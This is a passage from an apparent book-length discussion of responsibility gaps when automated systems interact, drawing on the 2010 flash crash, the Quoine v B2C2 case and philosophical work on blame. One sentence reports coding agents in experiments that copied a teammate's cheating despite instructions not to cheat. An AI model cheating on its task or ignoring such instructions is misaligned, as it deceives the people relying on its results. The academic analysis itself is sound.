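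This result is only a partial defence of the firms. It suggests that their programs did not malfunction and that no firm switched to a reckless new strategy that afternoon. But a strategy that is harmless on most days can still contribute to a crash, and here the firms traded as usual when an unusual order reached the market. Other researchers cannot easily check the result because the data are confidential and the CFTC closed off academic access after the first version of the paper came out. Those restrictions also prevented Kirilenko and colleagues from measuring the cost that the fast traders imposed on slower dealers.

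In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice alleged that fake sell orders from Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had also helped cause the crash. They accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to make others think there is more selling (or buying) interest than there is. An expert for the government presented statistics suggesting that large order imbalances of this sort affect prices.

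Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim using every order message in the E-mini market, stamped to the millisecond. Earlier studies had mostly looked at completed trades, but spoof orders are meant never to become trades. Using data from 34 days in 2010 and 2011, the researchers checked whether extra sell orders at each price level were followed by a price fall in the next five seconds. Sarao typically added 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels, some way from where trading was taking place. They estimated that adding this many contracts lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of 1 per cent). In the crash, the price fell by about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as much.

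Even that tiny effect was statistically significant only when the researchers included 6 May. They suggest that Sarao may have placed his usual orders on a day when prices fell for other reasons. Similar imbalances had appeared on several days in late April and early May without a crash. But an average over mostly ordinary days could miss an effect that appears only when a market is close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues admit that nobody can now rule out that other firms' programs were watching for distant orders and withdrew because of them.

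They also conclude that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would lead to it. In their view, the market was so unstable that any of millions of actions that day might have started the fall. They favour the joint report's explanation that a large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market caused the crash, and they built a simulation in which such sales produce crashes.

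Most accounts credit the five-second pause with ending the fall, but a finding that Aldrich and colleagues call preliminary raises some doubt. Reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as late, and the recovery started right afterwards. Traders may have left because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, and returned when the labels showed which prices were old. Alternatively, the delays may have been only a side effect of frantic trading.

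The sale and the fast traders' habits probably both count as causes on the weak test of causation that both booksellers passed, while Sarao's orders probably don't. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion, even after years of work by people with far better data than an ordinary investor could obtain. Someone who lost money that afternoon and wanted to sue would have had to begin by proving who caused the loss.

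### What happened to the money

Most people who held their shares from 2:30 to 3:30 lost little. The losers were mainly those who sold near the bottom, including small investors whose stop-loss orders worked as specified, and the buyers gained what these sellers lost. Investors in Waddell & Reed's funds also lost money, because the funds had sold billions of dollars' worth of futures into a falling market.

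That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade at a price at least 60 per cent above or below the last price at 2:40 p.m. Their general rules already let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but they chose the 60 per cent threshold only after the crash. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), written four days later, mentions Nasdaq's announcement of the threshold.

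Suppose two people each owned 200 shares that stood at $40 at 2:40. One person's stop-loss order sold hers at $15.80, down 60.5 per cent. The exchange cancels that trade, so she gets back her shares, which are again worth almost $40. The other person's order sold his at $16.20, down 59.5 per cent. His trade stands, so he has lost $4,760 even though he got a slightly better price than she did. Any threshold produces pairs like this, but here neither person could have known where it would be.

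Cancelling trades can also create new losers. If a trader bought 1,000 of these shares at $15.80 and resold them at $36 a few minutes later, cancelling only the purchase leaves her still owing 1,000 shares. If she now has to buy them at $39.50, she loses $3,500. Yet a collapsing market needs buyers like her, and market participants told the regulators' staff that uncertainty over which trades would stand affected their willingness to trade. The SEC later approved thresholds, fixed in advance, for cancelling trades.

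No regulator or court is known to have ordered anyone to compensate the people whose trades stood. The joint report did not accuse Waddell & Reed or the high-frequency firms of breaking any rule. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash. He agreed to give up about $12.9 million in trading gains and to pay the CFTC a penalty of twice that amount. Both sums were based on his gains over several years of trading, not on investors' losses on 6 May. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement, on top of the four months he had already spent in jail.

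The final distribution of losses depended mostly on the price at which each order happened to execute, not on fault, wealth or contribution to the crash.

### Quoine v B2C2: three automatic processes

Nobody could sort out the causes of the flash crash. The facts are almost completely clear in a much smaller case, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), because one firm sued another and the judges went through the programs step by step.

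Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users always had someone to trade with. A Quoine executive estimated that the firm did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the platform. It used a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders ran down and nobody replaced them.

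B2C2, a trading firm, also had a program on the platform. The program set its prices from other people's orders, so it needed a default price for when there were too few. B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, who had written most of the software, set the default at 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

Quoine also ran the third process. Some users traded with borrowed ether, and if the platform calculated that such a user might be unable to repay, it automatically bought ether on the user's behalf at the best price available. Automatic closures like these also helped drive the crypto crash of October 2025. On 19 April 2017, so few orders were left that the platform's calculations went wrong for two users, Pulsar Trading Capital and a Mr Tomita, and it began buying ether for them. For Pulsar, it took the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones, until it reached B2C2's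 at 10 bitcoin.

The result was 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin, an excess worth roughly $3.7 million at the time. Pulsar and Tomita did not have that much, so their accounts went negative. When Quoine's staff noticed the next day, they cancelled the trades and reversed the transfers. B2C2 sued Quoine for breach of contract.

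This case began with an ordinary oversight by Quoine, so it was not a purely emergent interaction. But the oversight alone would have caused only a shortage of orders. B2C2's program set the price of 10 bitcoin, and the platform's program accepted it. If Quoine had deliberately withdrawn as market maker for sound business reasons, the two programs could have made the same trades without anyone being at fault.

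### Why the exchange could not undo the trades

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the platform had filled it. Quoine pointed to another document on its website, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that Quoine had never properly told users that this warning was part of the contract. It also found that the warning would not have applied anyway, because it covered cases in which the system produced a price the user did not intend, and B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price its programmer had put in. The judges refused to read an unwritten power to cancel into the contract, since that would contradict the word "irreversible". They did not think an exchange should be able to review other people's bargains for reasonableness and undo the ones it disliked.

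Quoine's best argument was mistake, because Pulsar had believed it was buying at something like the market price. In Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known, provided it behaved unconscionably. These tests were hard to apply because two programs made the trades, and none of the people involved heard about them until afterwards.

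The majority, four of the five judges, considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The programs were *deterministic*, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so any relevant knowledge had to be the programmer's. The judges asked whether Boonen had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. They would also count anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, because otherwise a programmer could discover an error, leave the program running and claim ignorance.

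On the trial judge's findings, Boonen passed this test. He had included the default price mainly to keep the program running, and had lowered it twice, once from 50 bitcoin to 10. He knew the program would quote 10 if the orders ran out, but never saw a real possibility that anyone would pay it. He didn't know about Quoine's password problem. The trial judge called his design opportunistic but not sinister.

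Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected to this approach when the trial judge used it. They thought it unrealistic to ask whether a programmer in the past knew about a mistake that somebody would make in the future. The majority replied that it is enough if the programmer foresaw, or should have foreseen, the *type* of mistake and wrote the program to exploit it. The court was therefore asking whether a type of event was foreseeable, though the event was another person's error rather than a harm.

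The judges limited their test to deterministic programs. If a program had learned its own prices from experience, there might be no person who decided on 10 bitcoin, and a court could infer much less from the programmer's state of mind.

Lord Mance, the fifth judge, dissented. He thought it made little sense to decide the case by what a programmer had been thinking long before the trades. Computers have no state of mind, and Boonen had not considered these events at all. He preferred to ask how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have regarded such trades. He concluded that this trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong, so Quoine had been entitled to reverse the trades.

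Quoine had urged the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority found that artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not kept any right to a last look. In the majority's view, people who hand a decision to a program accept whatever it does within its settings, while Lord Mance thought they still don't accept a result that everyone would recognise as an error. His rule seems fairer in this case, where the price was wrong by a factor of 250. It would be harder to apply to a price that was wrong by a factor of two, and traders who rely on quick, final deals would then have to wait for a court to decide whether the deal counted.

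The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract. Quoine did not have to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had risen steeply since the trades, and the courts left the amount of damages to be decided later. Quoine had made the original error, but it bore the loss because it had reversed trades that it had promised were irreversible. If it had done nothing on 20 April, the losses would have fallen first on Pulsar and Tomita. They could have asked Quoine to cover them, but its terms disclaimed responsibility for users' losses on the platform.

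### How predictable each case was

The three automatic processes in Singapore were about as easy to predict as the pharmacy chains' orders. Anyone who had seen all three could have worked out the result without a simulation. No one had, but Quoine ran two of them. It knew that it supplied nearly all the market-making orders and that its platform would buy for borrowers at any price. Nobody predicted the trades, but Quoine could have worked out that borrowers might pay absurd prices if its own program stopped, even without knowing that B2C2's figure was 10. It also had six days to notice the problem.

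B2C2's position is a little better. Boonen could not see the password problem, and he had no reason to study how the platform treated borrowers. But he had planned for an empty order book, the condition under which the price would appear.

The flash crash combines several grades of unpredictability. No one could have predicted the minute it would begin, how far prices would fall or which shares would trade for a cent. If Aldrich and colleagues are right that any of millions of actions might have set it off, better measurement would hardly have helped. A trial run might have shown how likely such a crash was, but it would have needed the programs of many competing firms, or good imitations of them. No seller could have arranged that in an afternoon, though a regulator or an exchange might have done so over a year.

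CME had, however, foreseen this kind of harm well enough to build a defence against it. After the share crash of October 1987, a US presidential commission put much of the blame on large institutions that sold futures mechanically, whatever the price. CME had installed its five-second pause to stop falling prices from setting off more selling, and the pause probably worked. The share exchanges had no comparable automatic pause that covered an individual share everywhere it traded.

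Waddell & Reed could not have known *k*, but it did not need *k* to see that a program with no price limit would keep selling in a collapse. It had sold as many contracts before, using methods that took price into account.

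## The argument that nobody is responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. One of his examples was a lift system that learns to keep waiting times short. As Champagne recounts in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, the manufacturer may be able to prove that such a system will eventually run well, but cannot predict what it will do in a given situation. Suppose one night the system sends every lift to the lobby, and a doctor on the thirtieth floor reaches a patient ten minutes too late. The manufacturer built the system properly, the building's manager had good reason to use it, and neither could have known this would happen.

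*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) reduces Matthias's argument to two premises. The first is that people often cannot control or predict what a learning machine will do. The second is that a person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if people can control and predict it well enough. It follows that nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up the machines, so he expected society to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge.

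In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns will make choices they did not predict. The commander ordered the mission, but if the aircraft really chose its own target, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold him responsible for a choice he did not control. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes his own decisions but is too young to be responsible for them. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

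Sparrow concedes that unpredictability alone does not excuse the commander. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and he remains responsible if they do. In Sparrow's view, the commander of the aircraft has a better excuse only because the aircraft made a choice of its own. The booksellers' pricing programs and Waddell & Reed's selling program made no choices in that sense. An argument that nobody is responsible for what such programs do together therefore has to start from the claim that each party knew only its own part.

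### The argument for interactions

For an emergent interaction, the argument goes like this:

1. A party is morally responsible for a harm only if it had control over whether the harm happened, and knew or should have known that it might.
2. No party had either the control or the knowledge over the joint outcome.
3. The AI systems are not themselves responsible agents.
4. The parties are not responsible as a group.
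5. So nobody is responsible.

The argument works by elimination, so it succeeds only if the premises cover every candidate, including the developers and the platform operator. Premise 2 claims more than the argument needs. Because premise 1 requires both control and knowledge, the argument only has to show that each party lacked one of them. For example, either bookseller could on any day have stopped the fly book's price from rising, so the argument clears them only if they lacked the knowledge. Premise 4 raises separate questions about shared responsibility, which Miller (2025) discusses for autonomous weapons in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*.

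### Tracing a harm to an earlier decision

A driver has an epileptic seizure at the wheel, loses control of the car, and badly injures a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, argues that he is still responsible, because he knew he had epilepsy, could weigh the risk, and chose to drive. Philosophers call this *tracing*: someone who lacked control or knowledge when a harm occurred can still be responsible for it because of an earlier decision, made when he had both. The driver in Duff's example made no such decision, because he could not have foreseen his fit.

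The chapter applies the same reasoning to AI. The owner of a self-driving car does not know whether or when it will hit someone, but knows that it could. An owner who does not know this should have found out, so ignorance is no excuse. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes a similar case of culpable ignorance. An engineer makes no effort to anticipate the risks of a vehicle whose behaviour she can neither control nor predict precisely. She sends it out and it injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is obviously responsible. He concludes that a gap is possible only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when they occur. They would need to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the damage but would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did it.

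Johannes Himmelreich, in a 2019 reply to Matthias and Sparrow, argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does have control, once we are clear about what she controls. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

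By this test, she does not control whether the weapon bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in some similar situations it would have flown past them. But she does control whether there is a risk that it will bomb anyone. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot control which captive dies, but this does not excuse him.

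The commander of the weapon, unlike the killer, may have meant well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a rescue commander who knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber. Both the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but people can properly ask why she took the risk. The commander of the weapon is likewise answerable for taking a risk, though not for the particular bombing.

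This reply works quite well for the drug shortage. The second pharmacy chain controlled whether an order for 400 boxes might go out when stock was low, even though it did not control whether the wholesaler's stock would fall below 400 that morning. The clinic can therefore ask why the chain set no limit. However, Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk that someone took. If there is no lower bound on that probability, every deployer controls the risk of almost everything, and the reply no longer distinguishes the chain from anyone else who ordered antibiotics.

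### Where tracing fails

Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system that is usually more accurate than him and classifies it as benign. He does not recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. If the system is right in 80 of every 100 cases where the two disagree, a radiologist who always defers will be wrong in 20 of them, and one who never defers will be wrong in 80. We can trace this patient's death to the radiologist's decision to defer, even though it was the right decision.

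Tracing responsibility for a harm back to an earlier decision only moves the test of control and knowledge to that decision. If the decision was reasonable given what the person could have found out, it gives no grounds for blaming them for the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts this for unforeseeable consequences, and claims only that a lack of control doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap.

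Deciding not to deploy AI can also do harm. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, wants responsibility to stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. But he adds that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably have spared civilians may also have dirty hands. A deployer therefore can't escape responsibility just by keeping to the older method, and choosing the new one does not prove it was at fault.

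When both deployers were careful and nobody could have foreseen the harm, tracing leads back to two reasonable decisions. Premises 1 and 2 then hold, at least for blame. How often this happens depends on what counts as reasonable care. A bookseller who set no price ceiling and a pharmacy chain that set no order limit did not clearly take such care.

Daniel Tigard denies that any gap exists, even in cases like this. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as asking for reasons, imposing sanctions and correcting bad behaviour, and he thinks people can extend some of these to AI systems. That is easier to imagine for one badly behaved system than for an interaction in which neither system did anything wrong by itself. An engineer could correct the pair by changing either program, which would protect the clinic in future but would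 not give it an apology or an explanation for what happened.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think that disputes like this one repeat an older debate about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers hold that whether a person is responsible doesn't depend on what anyone feels, and that resentment is fair only when it fits the facts. On that view, a responsibility gap can exist however people respond. Others think that our practices of resenting and forgiving are part of what makes people responsible. If so, changing those practices could close a gap.

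### Whether the programs could be responsible

Hardly anyone would blame a rule that multiplies a price by 1.27, but premise 3 is more doubtful for AI agents that plan and can state reasons for what they do. Tigard thinks we can hold AI systems to account by correcting them, much as we do with people. The Cambridge chapter adds that moral practices change and that nobody can rule out machines that feel. It describes a scientist who gradually replaces all of a person's neurons with chips that do the same job, which raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to suppose that a machine might feel pain.

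Porter and colleagues deny that an AI system could have chosen to act otherwise. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages or restricting its freedom, but thinks neither would be punishment unless the robot suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the robot something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts any machine will ever meet this condition. If one did, armies would have to care about its death as they do about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots instead.

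Rejecting premise 3 would help less with interactions than with Sparrow's aircraft, which knew what it was doing when it bombed the soldiers. Even if both pharmacy programs had been moral agents, neither would have known the other's trigger, so both would have had the same excuse as their owners, ignorance. An agent that knows more than its owner would not always have that excuse. For example, the coding agents in Vaid's experiments that copied a teammate's cheating had been told not to cheat, so they could not claim ignorance if they could be responsible for anything.

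### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "responsibility gap" covers at least four problems, and that learning machines are only one cause.

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for a harm, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own actions to one another. Their example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that an AI system produced.
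- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system do not realise that it is their job to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

An interaction that no one could have foreseen with reasonable care creates a culpability gap, but only a partial moral accountability gap. Each pharmacy chain can explain its own rule, but neither can explain the shortage until someone puts the two rules together. If the chains keep their programs secret, that may never happen, even if the explanation is simple.

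A public accountability gap arises only if a public body is involved. Suppose a city's benefits program stops payments to anyone whose address it cannot confirm, and its housing program deletes the address of anyone whose payments have stopped. After one clerical delay, a tenant can't get back into either program. The clerk at each office can explain that office's rule but not how the two rules together keep her out.

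The active responsibility gap existed before the harm, so unpredictability did not create it. Each chain managed its own stock and the wholesaler filled the orders it received, so nobody had the job of asking what the two programs would do together. This gap makes the others more likely, but it is the easiest to close because someone can assign that job before anything goes wrong.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

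### Whether a gap would be bad

In 2016 John Danaher described a *retribution gap*. When a robot injures someone, people will want to punish a culprit, but there may be nobody who deserves it. Danaher feared that they would then pick a scapegoat. Navinder Sarao's case is a mild example. He was guilty of spoofing, but he also became the public face of a crash that his orders probably did not cause.

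Königs is much less worried. He argues that responsibility gaps occur only where people took due care. Careless people can still be blamed, so everyone still has a reason to be careful. This is his reply to the most obvious danger, that people who can't be blamed will stop trying to prevent harm. Königs also separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, so a victim may be owed money even when nobody is to blame.

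His reply is weaker for harms from interactions because it assumes that people can tell who was careless. A firm that never asks about other firms' programs can look just like one that had no way of finding out. Königs sets aside harms with many contributors, though he expects some of his findings to apply to them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to aim for a high level of safety.

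The Cambridge chapter points out that blame is not the only way to prevent a harm from happening again or to honour its victim. A programmer can repair a faulty system, and a funeral can express the worth of the person who died. Repair can be harder when the fault lies in how two firms' systems interact, because each firm can wait for the other to pay.

Champagne objects that Königs's position makes no sense. He thinks a responsibility gap that bothers nobody is like a calamity that bothers nobody, because "gap" already implies that something is missing. Königs anticipated this objection, and would say that there are no gaps if the definition of a gap includes the claim that someone ought to be responsible. So the disagreement is partly about what "gap" means, and whether it is bad that nobody is to blame for a particular harm is still an open question.

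By 2022 Danaher himself thought that some gaps were welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he considers decisions in which every option wrongs or fails someone. A doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it will carry a heavy burden whichever she chooses, and a machine that made the choice could relieve her of some of it. This argument does not extend easily to emergent interactions. Nobody at the pharmacy chains faced a tragic choice, so there was no such burden to relieve. The most one can say for a gap in such a case is that it spares people who took proper care from being punished for bad luck.

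### Hurricanes, bridges and bank runs

A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible and there is a need for someone to be. People don't look for someone to blame for a hurricane, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, makes a similar point about the movements of the planets, for which no human is responsible and nobody thinks anyone should be. Champagne thinks the need for responsibility arises with robots because people make them.

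Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. Society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept some AI failures on similar terms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because it is still unclear what reasonable precautions for AI would be. Those precautions are even less clear for a program that will interact with other programs its deployer has never seen.

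London's Millennium Bridge is a helpful comparison because its problem also came from an interaction. When it opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways because walkers adjusted their steps to its small movements, which made the movements larger. Each walker was behaving normally. The operators closed the bridge, and the engineers found the cause, published it and fitted dampers. Unlike a hurricane, the bridge had operators and engineers whom the public could reasonably expect to do all this, even if they had not been negligent.

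Himmelreich's definition of a gap suggests another comparison between these harms and natural disasters. He counts a case as a gap only if a person who had done what the machine did would have been responsible. For an interaction, the test is whether people would have been responsible if they had carried out both sides. In a bank run, each depositor sensibly withdraws her savings because others are withdrawing theirs, and the bank fails although no single depositor is to blame. If two programs produce a harm in the same way, automation has not removed any responsibility that people would have had.

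Königs objects that the answer depends on details the definition leaves out, such as what the imagined person knew. In the case of the fly book, a clerk who mechanically multiplied by 1.27 would be as blameless as the program, but a bookseller who set prices herself would have seen that something was wrong long before the price reached $23 million. If automation replaced her, it did remove someone who would have noticed, but the owner decided to replace her, and tracing leads back to that decision.

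### The seller of 6 May 2010

Waddell & Reed could not have known how many times other traders would pass its contracts on, and it had no control over their programs. So premise 2 looks true of the firm if the premise is about the whole crash.

Himmelreich's definition of control requires that the outcome would not have occurred without the order. If Aldrich and colleagues are right that any of millions of actions might have started the fall that day, a crash might have happened anyway, so the firm did not control even the risk of a crash. But it did control whether its own program might sell tens of thousands of contracts into a collapsing market, so it is answerable for that risk.

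Whether the firm also deserves blame depends on whether it was reasonable to use a program that ignored the price. The firm had a legitimate reason to sell, and a fixed price limit could have stopped the sale just when prices were falling and the firm most needed protection. But the firm had taken account of the price in its earlier large sale, and a program that slowed down when prices fell sharply would have kept some of the protection with less danger to everyone else. This justifies criticizing the firm's choice, but not blaming the firm for the whole crash.

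The argument that nobody is to blame is stronger for the high-frequency firms. Their programs traded much as they did on ordinary days, so anyone tracing the harm would arrive at strategies that had usually been harmless. No single firm could have learned from its own records how all the firms would behave when a large sell order met a market with few buyers.

The man whose stop-loss order sold his shares at $16.20 could fairly ask Waddell & Reed why its program sold without regard to price. He would have a harder time blaming the firm for his whole loss, which also depended on the buyers who had withdrawn, the exchanges' cancellation threshold, and his own instruction to sell automatically.

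## Whether the parties are responsible together

The parties that contributed to the loss of the man who sold his shares at $16.20 may be responsible for it together, even if no single party is to blame for all of it. The argument that nobody is responsible depends on the premise that they are not responsible together, which is more plausible for some collections of people than for others.

### Many hands

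The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands". His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively, and instead asked what each official had caused and what each had chosen.

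Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computers in 1996 and updated her argument with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). She describes the problem at four levels. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about its software. Different teams write different parts, often with code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. And it can be hard to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the machine. Emergent interactions arise at the third level, where programs meet other programs, but the problem may also occur at the other levels inside each firm.

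The problem of many people contributing to a harm is separate from the problem of unpredictable machines. Suppose a doctor scribbles a dose, a clerk types 100 milligrams instead of 10, the software doesn't enforce a maximum, and a tired nurse gives the dose shown on the screen. Many people contributed to the overdose, but it was predictable. A hobbyist who builds a learning robot may have no idea what it will do in her garden, but if it digs up her neighbour's roses, he knows that she is the one to answer for it.

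When many hands contribute to a harm, someone may well be responsible, but finding out who is difficult, and investigation helps with this. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through the components of a machine-learning system as a technical challenge that people can meet. The judges in Singapore similarly went through three automatic processes step by step. Investigation helps less when the harm was unpredictable. Even after someone has explained the drug shortage, both pharmacy chains can still say that they hadn't known.

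### Groups that can act

List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that some groups can bear responsibility in their own right. Building on work by the philosopher Philip Pettit, he sets three conditions for both people and groups. A person or group must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgment. It must have the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it. It must also have control over its choices. A firm, a court or a state can meet all three conditions because it has procedures for forming views and acting on them.

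Pettit argued that such a group can even do something that none of its members supports. Suppose three hospital directors vote separately on whether a program is accurate, legal and affordable, and the hospital will buy it if a majority votes yes on each question. Each director thinks the program fails one test, but they all disagree about which one. Every question passes two to one, so the hospital buys a program that all three directors think it shouldn't buy. Pettit would hold the hospital responsible but not any of the directors. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees disagree, because any director could have stopped the purchase by also voting no on a second question.

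List takes from Pettit the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but no individual bore legal responsibility on anything like the scale of the disaster. If the company itself can be responsible, it can be blamed for the disaster even though no individual can be blamed to that extent.

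List warns, however, that we can't infer that a group is responsible just because it would be bad if nobody were. He imagines pedestrians converging in a way nobody could foresee and causing a stampede, although they, the police and the local government have all behaved properly. The pedestrians are too loose a collection to be an agent, and he thinks nobody is responsible.

Firms that meet only through an exchange resemble the pedestrians more than the ferry company. The 16 high-frequency traders of 6 May were rivals with no common aim and no way to make decisions together. The exchange is an organised group, with staff, rules and the power to halt trading, so it is responsible for how it runs the market, but not for whatever its customers do there.

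Under List's conditions, if the pharmacy chains set up a joint safety office with access to both programs, they create a body that could have foreseen the shortage and can be to blame for it. This is awkward, because the chains can avoid creating such a body by never speaking to each other.

### Crowds that fail to organise

In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a crowd of strangers can be responsible for failing to organise. Her example is a group of subway passengers who watch one person attack another. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid 2016) discusses a version in which the attacker is stronger than any one passenger, but two acting together could stop him. No passenger has to confront him alone, but Held thinks that in some such cases all the passengers are responsible for not forming a group that could act.

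Schmid objects that one passenger may beg the others for help while they look away. The passengers, including her, have failed to act together, yet she has done nothing wrong, so the blame can't fall on every member. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* (2018) concludes that only the individuals who failed to do their part are responsible, and that there is nothing beyond them to blame. Schmid wants to keep the idea that the passengers are jointly responsible, provided they are jointly aware of the situation as something for *us* to deal with. On either view, the victim can ask each passenger who looked away why he did so.

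Held also requires people to be aware of what they are doing. Someone who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he didn't know anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell without knowing it is wired to a bomb is not. Before the first shortage, the pharmacy chains were between these two cases, because they knew of this kind of danger but not that their own programs posed it. After it, they were more like the subway passengers, because they knew what could happen and that they could talk to each other about it.

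Held's argument fits the share exchanges on 6 May better than it fits the traders. The traders had a few minutes, and thousands of other accounts were active in the same market. The exchanges were few and knew one another, and the crash of 1987 had shown the damage mechanical selling could do. They agreed that evening on which trades to cancel, so they could organise quickly. An investor can fairly ask why they hadn't already agreed on a pause that would cover an individual share everywhere it traded.

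### Two programs that pick the same hour

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, the logicians Naumov and Tao (2025) give a more exact account of when nobody is individually responsible. They start from the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he could have done otherwise. They take this to require that, at some point, he had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome *whatever anyone else did*.

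Suppose two firms in an office building back up their data each night over a shared connection. Each firm's program picks 1 a.m. or 2 a.m., and both pick at the same moment. If they pick the same hour, the connection fails, and so does the burglar alarm of the jeweller downstairs.

| | Second program picks 1 a.m. | Second program picks 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| **First program picks 1 a.m.** | alarm fails | alarm works |
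| **First program picks 2 a.m.** | alarm works | alarm fails |

Every row and every column includes a case where the alarm fails, so neither firm can guarantee on its own that the alarm will work. Together they could guarantee it by agreeing on different hours. If the alarm fails, neither firm is individually responsible on this definition, although the pair could have prevented the failure.

Now let the second program see the first one's choice before picking. It can always take the other hour, so the second firm is responsible for any failure. In symbols, let H(*a*, *b*) mean that the alarm fails when the programs pick hours *a* and *b*:

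- The first firm could prevent the failure alone: ∃*a* ∀*b* ¬H(*a*, *b*), which is false.
- The two could prevent it together: ∃*a* ∃*b* ¬H(*a*, *b*), which is true.
- The second firm could prevent it after seeing the first choice: ∀*a* ∃*b* ¬H(*a*, *b*), which is true.

Picking an hour later doesn't help the second program unless it can see what the first one picked.

Road traffic works in a similar way. As Jiang and Naumov point out in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), give-way signs and priority rules settle who must react to whom. But fixing who acts first does not always help. Their *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a prisoner who will escape execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. The board couldn't have saved him alone either, because the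 governor might have refused. So neither is responsible on this definition, whichever decides first.

The definition is strict, and the party that meets it is often the platform operator. In the drug shortage, neither chain could have guaranteed that the clinic would get its box, because the other chain might have bought everything, but the wholesaler could have done so by holding back twenty boxes.

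### What it takes to leave no gap

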